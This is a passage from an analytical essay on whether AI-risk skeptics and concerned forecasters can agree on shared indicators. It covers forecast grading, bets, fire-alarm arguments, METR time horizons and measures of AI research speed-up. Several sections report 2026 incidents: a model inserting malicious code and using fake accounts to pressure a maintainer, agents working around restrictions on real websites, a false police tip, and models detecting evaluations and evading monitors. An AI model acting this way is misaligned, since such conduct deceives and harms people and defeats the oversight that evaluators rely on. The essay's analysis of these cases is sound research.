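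The 65% figure is an average across categories of predictions, while the mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. Averaging by category is defensible because seven of the 15 were about computing power, but a method fixed in April 2025 would have been more convincing. The results also varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, scores in the scenario rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

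*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raises the estimate to 70–90%. It omits some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two grades aren't directly comparable. It also reports that two predictions missed: China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had not risen as predicted. The update suggests that a different measure may have been better, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. That may be right, but skeptics distrust this kind of reinterpretation.

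A good grade so far is weak evidence for either side, because both expected these few years to go similarly. *Second Thoughts* pointed out that the scenario depends above all on how much AI speeds up AI research, and that the scenario's authors had given themselves only 17% on that measure. Lifland replied that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so their figure is "more of an educated guess". Kokotajlo added that they had lowered their estimate of the starting point, so the low grade didn't mean growth had been that slow.

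A hypothetical example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose the scenario had AI multiplying research speed by 1.3 at the start and 1.6 by the time of grading, but its authors now think the true figures were 1.1 and 1.35. The multiplier has grown by 0.05 from the original 1.3, which is 17% of the predicted 0.3. It has grown by 0.25 from the revised 1.1, which is 83%. When forecasters can re-estimate both the starting and the final value, it is hard for the forecast to clearly fail.

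The same uncertainty affects their dates. In one simple model from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo assumes that AI currently makes coding twice as fast and that the speed-up's excess over 1 doubles every five months. He also assumes that a twentyfold speed-up would amount to full automation of coding. The excess grows from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If AI makes coding only 1.2 times as fast today, near the top of the range in one METR study, full automation takes 33 months. If AI makes it four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, full automation takes 13 months.

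AI Futures Project does change its forecasts when the evidence changes. After faster progress in coding early in 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The year before, his median had moved later. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The speed-up of AI research may therefore be the closest thing the two sides have to a shared crux, though it is very hard to measure.

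Revenue is easier to observe, but the two sides also interpret it differently. Kokotajlo cites the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue as evidence of real-world capability. *Second Thoughts* replied that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $60 billion a year was extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for AI as capable as the benchmarks suggest.

### What a bet can show

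To make a bet, both sides must agree on its wording, its deadline and which outcome makes each of them the winner. In early 2022 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, recorded opposing forecasts on whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. They bet for credit instead of money. If the forecasts are taken as exactly 8% and 16%, success is twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so it would give one bit of evidence for that view. Failure would favour Christiano's view by a ratio of only 0.92 to 0.84, or 0.13 bits.

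Christiano also wrote that if AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Both changes imply a likelihood ratio of roughly 2, in line with the terms of the bet. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won. But they failed to solve the sixth and hardest problem, which Christiano had given AI less than a 4% chance of solving, so he would have won a bet worded slightly differently.

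This is a good model for a shared indicator, because Christiano said both what he expected and how he would react if he was wrong. But the result is small, since one bit only doubles the odds, while the concerned person and the skeptic in the earlier example differ by a factor of 250, or about eight bits. Both men were already worried about AI, so the bet didn't test a skeptic.

Betting on catastrophe itself is harder, because nobody can collect after the end of the world. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Under the bet, which is still open, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030.

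Yudkowsky could accept these terms without putting the chance of doom at 50% or more, because the payment also works as a loan. If he could invest the $100 at 5% a year above inflation for 13 years, he would have about $189 and would break even with a chance of doom of about 6%. At 2% he would have $129 and would need a chance of about 35%. So the terms reflect interest rates as much as views about AI. Someone replying to Kokotajlo and Alexander in *AI 2027*'s discussion thread offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but noted that a worried person might get better terms from a bank, and that someone who is certain that doom or utopia will soon follow AGI has little use for winnings afterwards.

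Even if Caplan wins his bet in 2030, nobody will have learned much about the risk in the 2040s. Bets on nearer milestones work better because they can show who understands AI progress, but they can't show whether reaching a milestone makes catastrophe more likely.

### A contest between theories of consciousness

In a project more ambitious than a bet, neuroscientists in the Cogitate Consortium, a large group of laboratories, tested two theories of consciousness and published the results in *Nature* in April 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts form a single whole, and in humans it arises mainly towards the back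 of the brain.

Leading supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed on their predictions before anyone collected the data. The researchers showed 256 people images such as faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with three methods. If integrated information theory was right, areas at the back of the brain should stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the image was visible. If workspace theory was right, the prefrontal cortex should show a burst of activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

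Both theories got some things right but failed in important ways. Activity at the back of the brain tracked how long an image lasted, but the sustained synchronisation there was missing. The prefrontal cortex carried some information about what people saw, but less than workspace theory predicted, and the second burst of activity was mostly absent.

The leading supporters of both theories stood by them, and the dispute remained heated. In September 2023, after publicity about the early results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

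The contest still left each side with a failed prediction that it had accepted as a fair test and now has to explain. But the experiment tested what the theories imply about vision in a laboratory, and supporters could give up one of those implications without giving up the theory, much as Narayanan and Kapoor could give up their prediction about forecasting without giving up their broader view. AI researchers should probably expect even less from a single test, since neuroscientists can at least run another experiment on the same question.

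### The case that there will be no fire alarm

Some worried researchers think it is a mistake to look for an agreed signal. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, October 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% did when two actors sat calmly beside them. Yudkowsky thinks people are afraid of looking foolish. He considers a fire alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, and thinks it helps mainly by letting everyone know that it is now acceptable to leave.

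He then argues that AI will never produce such a sign. His first reason is that even inventors can fail to see their own invention coming, which leaves most outsiders little chance. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. Researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard.

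Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. Within months, an unexpected advance brought Winograd scores much closer to the level the panellist had ruled out.

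His remaining reason is that after any milestone, someone can plausibly say the task turned out to be easier than it looked. The first impressive feats AI achieves will tend to be those that people had wrongly thought difficult. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about how easy chess was than about how close AGI was.

This argument gives strong reason to doubt that any signal will be decisive, but much less reason to doubt that a signal can be informative. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 is useful even though people can dispute it. Yudkowsky himself "updated significantly" when AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, because the program used fairly general methods.

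His view makes years without a warning less reassuring, because if a warning was unlikely anyway, its absence should lower a forecast of catastrophe only slightly. This reasoning isn't irrational, though skeptics may find it too convenient. Someone who holds this view has to look elsewhere for reassuring evidence.

### Would a warning make anyone act?

A signal can inform people without making them act, and this is the point on which critics of warning signs have their best evidence. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall people saying that the world would pay attention if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and the response was close to "a collective shrug". Each case was minor or staged, and by the time a more serious one happened,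 the subject no longer seemed new.

They also doubt that a real disaster would help. An AI weak enough to fail would not be a superintelligence, so companies could blame the person who misused it or argue that the answer is smarter AI. Their main precedent is COVID-19, where even the possibility that a laboratory leak had killed millions of people did not lead to a worldwide ban on making viruses more dangerous for research.

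Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, is less certain. In *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* (2021) he defined an alarm as something that would make about 90% of AI researchers sound seriously worried, and gave rough probabilities, which he didn't claim he could defend, for many ways it could happen. He put a 30% chance on badly behaved AI assistants setting off an alarm, and another 30% on several such incidents getting publicity without setting one off. For self-rewriting malware he gave 10% and 60%, because he expected people to blame the humans who made it.

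Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, rejects the comparison with fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks societies usually respond to danger through accumulating evidence, widening discussion, and a few people who are willing to be embarrassed early. Later events fit this account fairly well, because the majority in the 2026 survey of AI researchers came to favour a slowdown without any agreed alarm. But that majority doesn't mean AI development has slowed, and Grace wasn't sure the gradual process would be fast enough.

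An alarm that came just before strong AGI would be useless even if everyone believed it. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", early achievements that would show human-level AI was getting close. But according to a reply in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, this works only if there is ample time between the canaries and AGI.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one. They compare this to the United States invading Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to invade and now had an excuse. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *AI safety*, similarly wanted people to spell out the alarms and the responses to them in advance.

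Grace gives the most practical version of this advice, arguing that fire alarms don't occur naturally, so people who want one for AI should build it. This would involve choosing measurable benchmarks before social pressure sets in, getting respected authorities to agree on what reaching each one would mean and what precautions should follow, and publicising how close AI is to reaching them. Grace adds that such an alarm needn't be accurate to get people moving. That may be true for evacuating a building, which takes only a few minutes, but a skeptic asked to support a halt to AI development will want to know the false-alarm rate first.

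## Where the proposed AI signals stand in December 2026

Grace advised choosing measurable benchmarks for AI before social pressure sets in. The closest thing to such a list is the set of questions that skeptics and worried experts answered for FRI in spring 2023, and almost half the period they cover has passed. Rosenberg and colleagues published the exact wording of the questions, so anyone can check them against events since then.

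### Eight of the 2023 questions

The table gives each camp's median answers from 2023. "Risk" means the forecast probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, both if the event happens and if it doesn't. The last column is a judgement based on public evidence, not an official resolution.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no | December 2026 |
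|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | Met |
| AI writes better AI-writing software unasked and deploys it without permission | 10% | 30% / 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% / 0.10% | Not met |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% | Disputed |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.20% / 0.10% | Open until 2030 |
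| Computing needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% | No public case |
| US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | Apparently not met |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | Disputed |
| Evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | Not met |

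The concerned camp's medians add up to about 2.7 expected events by the deadline, and the skeptics' to about 1.3. One has clearly happened so far, which doesn't favour either camp.

The deadlines vary. The coding question closes before January 1, 2030, and the replication question closes on December 31, 2030. Several others give the deadline only as "by 2030", which could mean either date. At the present pace of AI progress, the extra year could change some of the answers.

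AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, but the answer to the question about AI writing AI is still no. A yes requires the system to act "without being asked" and to deploy its work "without asking for permission", whereas Anthropic's engineers ask for the code and supervise the work. Those conditions probably explain why the participants agreed so well. All but one of them thought a yes would be a bad sign, and the exception would not have changed their forecast. But the same conditions mean that AI could take over nearly all AI research on request and the answer would still be no.

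The coding question has the opposite fault, since almost any answer is defensible. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude released a proof of about 17 million lines of code, which compiled without errors and passed several independent checkers. That is far more than 10,000 lines, and as close to bug-free as code gets. But a checker can verify every step of a proof, while ordinary programs rarely come with a complete statement of what they should do. One success also doesn't show that AI can do this "reliably". The answer matters little, because the median skeptic's forecast was 0.12% either way.

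Nobody can resolve the forecasting question yet, because it concerns a contest to be held in 2030. An AI system and ten superforecasters would answer the same 100 questions, half on subjects with long records, such as the price of oil, and half on subjects without them, such as a small-town mayoral race. For a yes, the AI system would have to beat the team's median forecast, which is harder than beating a typical member because individual errors partly cancel out. If Alexander is right about how good AI forecasters already are, a yes is likely. After a yes, the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe would be 0.20%, twice what it would be after a no.

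A hundredfold fall in computing needs within a month would be extraordinary, since even tenfold efficiency gains every year would take two years to produce it. Both camps therefore tended to treat such a fall as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. But the question could also resolve yes for a more ordinary reason, because its wording doesn't distinguish the computing used to train a model from the computing used to run it. Suppose a company sets a benchmark record by running 10,000 copies of a model for several days, and a rival matches it a month later with 100 copies. If the computing used to run models counts, the question resolves yes, even though the first company may simply have used more copies than it needed.

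The two camps were furthest apart on whether the US government would require testing. The concerned camp gave it 80% and the skeptics 10%, but the answer would not have changed either camp's forecast of catastrophe. No general federal requirement appears to be in force, and the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models did not require testing. Read literally, though, the question may already have been settled when the camps answered it, because US regulators were reviewing AI software for medical scans before companies could sell it. The question was presumably meant to be about a rule for general-purpose AI, but its wording was only "AI systems".

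For the shutdown question, Rosenberg and colleagues listed seven kinds of power-seeking behaviour, including hacking, manipulating people into acting for the system, and getting around its developers' restrictions. The system must have cost at least $10 million to develop. Some incidents in 2026 seem to fit the list, but it is less clear that developers then tried to "disable or destroy" the system. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause disabled the models in one sense, but a skeptic could fairly reply that OpenAI resumed training and evaluation afterward, and that gaining limited access isn't necessarily seeking power.

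The replication question was the best convergent crux of 2023, and its rules are the strictest. An evaluator must find all three abilities, either under real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. If evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That assessment is hard to reconcile with a finding that the models could spread and evade shutdown in the wild. Some of the relevant skills have improved. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that recent models more often evaded a limited monitor when told to leave weak simulated test environments, but those tests were not realistic enough to satisfy the rules.

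The absence of a finding so far should have reassured worried people a little. The concerned participant in the median pair gave the finding a 31.5% chance of appearing by the end of 2030, and would have lowered her probability of catastrophe from 22.9% to 19.4% if it had not. If she had thought it equally likely to appear in each of the 91 months from June 2023 to December 2030, 42 months without it should have lowered her probability to about 21.6%. The right reduction is probably smaller, because most people would expect the abilities to arrive late in the period.

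### The mathematics question

The answer to the mathematics question would be yes only if an AI system was "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems from 1900, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the Millennium problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Two of them have been solved since September.

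The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether, under these equations, a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth could reach infinite speed at some point. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had proved it could. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents exchanged almost 5 million messages and found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An OpenAI researcher said the computing cost several million dollars.

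The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected pattern. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the proof exists only as Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Rosenberg and colleagues counted an AI system as "responsible for" a solution if researchers at Open Philanthropy judged that people had identified "the key pieces of a solution" by prompting it. A strict judge might hesitate over Navier–Stokes because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already worked out how to build a flow with the required infinite speed by combining an endless sequence of simpler flows. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem,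 and the agents removed that defect. On the Riemann hypothesis, MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search over many months and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The definition doesn't require the AI to have worked alone or supplied every key piece, so a fair panel should find that AI was responsible for at least one of the two solutions.

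The Riemann proof is also an example of how quickly people can settle a hard question when they have fixed the rules beforehand. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four things to check in any proof of this kind. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, went through all four within a day and set out the results in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

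- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib before the proof appeared.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

A question about the prize money would still be open. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". But the institute's rules also require the broad acceptance that comes from human understanding, and it expects reaching that understanding to be arduous. So for now, whether the proof counts depends on whether FRI's wording or the institute's is used.

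The skeptics had given this event a 20% chance and the concerned camp 10%, so the skeptics' forecast was better. That reverses the pattern of the 2022 tournament, in which experts expected more from AI than superforecasters did. This is weak evidence about which camp understands AI better, because it is a single question that each group of 11 considered for about ten minutes.

Both camps said in advance how the answer would affect their estimates. The median skeptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. The median concerned participant would be slightly less worried after a yes, at 20%, than after a no, at 23.8%. (That difference may not describe any real person, because each figure is a separate median.) For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to increase disagreement by 1.6%. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*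 (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates predicts that people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours. Yet both camps had said that something like it would hardly affect their view of catastrophe.

There is a good case that they were right. A proof has an exact goal and can be checked reliably, and finding one doesn't require robots, money or anyone's trust. Skeptics mostly doubted that AI would soon gain physical reach and authority, or that it would want to harm people, and proving a theorem is not direct evidence about either. They already expected AI to master most mental work this century, so for them a success in 2026 is mainly evidence that this could happen sooner than they thought.

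But FRI asked its participants about only one solved problem. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt each. That is better evidence of rapid general progress than one proof that an expert spent months getting a model to produce. Someone who thinks rapid progress is dangerous, as the median expert on FRI's panel does, can reasonably become more worried. A skeptic can remain unworried without breaking a promise, since the skeptics said in 2023 that they would barely change their views.

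### The length of task that AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put AI progress on a single scale. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take to do them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes people a time $t$, a curve of this kind gives the model's chance of success as

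$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ describes how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, so a model with a ten-hour horizon might need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours.

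A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If $\beta$ is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 4 hours. If $\beta$ is 0.7, the limit is about 2.2 hours. Two people who agree about the model's performance can therefore quote time horizons that differ by a factor of seven.

METR controls the tasks and the scoring, so the series is more independent than a company's own benchmark results, but METR still needs a company's permission to test a model that isn't public. The record also moves in jumps, because it changes only when someone tests a better model. The record at 80% reliability doubled within three weeks in the spring of 2026, so a crux that closed at the start of those weeks could have resolved differently from one that closed at the end.

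The dispute is mostly about what the trend implies for ordinary work. METR's tasks have clearer instructions and more definite criteria for success than most jobs. Few of the tasks are very long, so estimates for the strongest models depend on a handful of them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have argued that it is misguided to use the graph to predict what future AI can do. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, goes further and thinks nobody should change their views because of it.

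Zero seems too low, because an uneven set of tasks can still show that one model is much better than another, even if the number of hours means little outside the test. The critics have a stronger case against extrapolation, since the graph doesn't show why the trend should continue or how far success on tidy tasks carries over to untidy ones.

The series is important to AI 2027, which uses it to help date the automation of coding. AI 2027 also predicts that AI will be able to complete three-week coding tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, which means a horizon of about 120 working hours. The horizon was 3.1 hours in early May, so reaching 120 would take just over five doublings in under eight months, or one every six and a half weeks. Models released since May have presumably done better than 3.1 hours, but if the prediction fails, that would be evidence against the speed of the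 scenario.

METR's graph would be a poor crux for FRI's median skeptic even if it were flawless, because that skeptic's forecast didn't depend on the coding question at all. The graph shows how fast one ability is growing, but the two camps disagree about what will follow from that growth.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The speed-up of AI research matters to both the AI 2027 authors and their critics, but until recently outsiders had little to go on except surveys and anecdotes. Several figures from Anthropic now bear on the question:

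| Measure | Figure | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code contributions written by Claude, September 2026 | Over 90% | Anthropic |
| Daily code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level | Anthropic |
| Share of AI research and development work led by Claude, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, using ratings from its own models |
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, October 2026 | About twice that of March 2024 to October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's internal data |

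Anthropic gave the two figures on code in an October securities filing and the share of research work in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. METR's estimate comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

The 45-fold increase in code is consistent with only a doubling in the pace of research. The quantity of code is a bad measure of its value, since an AI model can write a thousand lines where a careful engineer would have written fifty. Research also requires computing time for experiments, and people still have to decide which ones to run.

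The 26% figure is modest too. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work. If METR is right about the cause, much of the gain must therefore come from AI helping people with work they still lead, or from some kinds of work mattering more than others.

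Anthropic controls nearly all the evidence. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to impress investors, although false statements in a securities filing can bring legal penalties. METR's assessment is more independent, but METR could see only what Anthropic showed it. Readers can see even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so because the evidence might help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate reason, but skeptics still have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed.

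METR and Anthropic have also described the acceleration differently. METR thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated it. In November Anthropic announced that it had met its own safety threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. A shared question would need to specify whether an expectation counts.

A worried expert can take a doubling as the first measured cycle of the feedback loop in which better AI builds better AI. A skeptic can accept the same figure but note that it applies to "well-specified tasks", which AI improves at most easily. Progress on them may not carry over to messier work, and slow institutions outside the company may limit its effect.

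The next few assessments could separate these views better than the first one did. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, the pace should keep rising, perhaps to three or four times the old rate by late 2027. If AI has given researchers a one-off boost, the pace should settle at about double the old rate. Any comparison would also have to account for computing budgets, since a company that buys twice as many chips may go faster for that reason alone. METR would need to repeat the assessment with the same tasks and access, which requires Anthropic's agreement.

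### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

The institute then replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person. But when asked separately, the same model often judged that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

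On October 9, Anthropic published a broader review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. In one case from July, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune in October.

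These cases are closer than any theorem to what worries people. Another of the 2023 questions was whether a leading model would give a significant example of power-seeking by showing that it could deceive human experts for a sustained period, and the fake accounts come close to that. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance and would have put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.22% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. It is doubtful that July's incident qualifies, because a burst of fake accounts that achieved nothing isn't clearly sustained deception.

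A concerned reader will notice that the model went ahead even though it could recognise the harm when asked. A skeptic will notice that the attack failed, and that the testers had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and left its internet access on. Both are accurate, but they disagree about which test conditions resemble future use. Internet access makes the test more realistic if companies will soon run millions of agents with it, while the lack of safeguards makes it less realistic if companies will always keep them on.

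A count of such incidents would be a poor indicator, because it depends on how thoroughly companies check for them. Suppose an agent misbehaves once in 100,000 sessions, and a company runs a million sessions a month but checks only a random 1% of them. It should expect to find one case every ten months. If it starts checking every session, it should expect to find ten a month, even though the model hasn't changed. A simple count would therefore make the companies that check most carefully look the most dangerous. A rate measured under fixed conditions would be much better, but companies would have to publish how many sessions they ran and how many they examined.

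### When models recognise a test

A rate would still be hard to interpret if models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no misbehaviour. The formula used earlier for an alarm with a clean record gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials, only 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Forty clean trials rule out only rates above 7.2% at the same confidence. That upper limit is about 24 times as high, and it would be higher still if the model had suspicions it didn't express.

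A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that believes it may behave no differently. However, recent models have become both better behaved in tests and more likely to suspect them. Help Net Security reported in November that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

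The fall from 39% to 3.1% may be a great success, but the result alone can't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves any better than Mythos 5 when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of these scenarios too, always behaved well when it did, and otherwise misbehaved as often as Mythos 5. Its overall rate would be 4% of 39%, or about 1.6%, which is lower than the rate Anthropic measured. The 96% comes from a different test, and better training is at least as plausible an explanation. Still, the two camps would need a way to tell these explanations apart before a low rate could reassure them both.

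Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to detect suspicion. The UK institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. If suspicion appears in a future model's reasoning in only 20% of cases, the model may be less suspicious than Mythos 5.2, or its reasoning may show less of its suspicion.

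Redaction creates a similar difficulty for people outside the companies. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR wrote that examples withheld from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who assumed that the withheld evidence resembled the published evidence would have been too optimistic. METR agreed that the risk was low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", so forecasters will draw different lessons from the review if they remember only the agreement or only the criticism.

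Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Once the best models answer 97% of the questions on a test, a much better model can gain at most three points, and some of the remaining questions may have wrong answers in the answer key. A crux tied to such a test can then no longer track progress, at a time when progress may matter most. Researchers replace the test with a harder one, but the old and new scores don't form a single series. Open problems in mathematics avoid this because the supply is unlimited, but they have no fixed order of difficulty.

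Test conditions also change, often for good reasons. After the October review, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Incidents on real websites during those evaluations should therefore fall to almost zero, whatever the models are like. If the two camps had agreed in September to count such incidents until 2030, the suspension would have put the skeptics on course to win.

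## A procedure for building a shared indicator

Nobody can foresee every change like Anthropic's suspension of internet access, but a careful procedure can resolve many disputes before either side knows who would benefit. This one has nine steps. FRI has tried about half of them on AI risk, and the others come from economics or are still proposals.

| Step | Has anyone tried it for AI risk? |
|---|---|
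| 1. Fix the ultimate question | Yes, in both FRI studies |
| 2. Draw candidate signals from both camps | Yes, though most of the experts interviewed were worried ones |
| 3. Write the threshold, deadline, data access and judge | Partly. FRI wrote detailed rules, but apparently nobody has secured company data for a shared question |
| 4. Collect forecasts and check that they fit together | Yes |
| 5. Rank signals for each camp and for pairs of opponents | Yes |
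| 6. Test on smaller past events | No |
| 7. Set the threshold by the cost of errors | No |
| 8. Publish the promised updates | Partly, mostly as group averages |
| 9. Review and retire | Not yet |

### From a worry to a written question

Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 1%. Before looking for signals, they should check that they mean the same thing by "AI catastrophe". They might agree that a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, but they also need a rule for when AI counts as the cause. McCaslin and colleagues counted AI as the cause if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without its substantial involvement in the year before. Under that rule, a plague that terrorists designed with AI's help six months earlier would count, but one they designed three years earlier might not.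 Two people who read the rule differently could mistake a disagreement about the definition for one about AI.

Candidate signals should come from both camps, since FRI's staff guessed badly what worried experts would find informative. Interviews also produced a larger share of topics about harm done by AI than forecasting websites did in McCaslin and colleagues' study, about 20% compared with 7%. The skeptical superforecasters in that study tended to find concrete harms most informative.

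Interviews take a lot of work, so the same study suggests writing only one or two questions from each, perhaps with help from language models. Using existing lists of questions takes even less work. *AI safety forecasting questions*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, rates the importance of each question from one to three stars. It also labels the most important ones by whether they suit a forecasting tournament or need a research project. The question of when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem got one star, which fits how little both camps expected to learn from it.

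In the invented example, the skeptic says that AI systems depend on people who can switch them off, and that he would worry if one survived while people were trying to stop it. The concerned forecaster thinks this could happen soon. They agree on the following wording for C:

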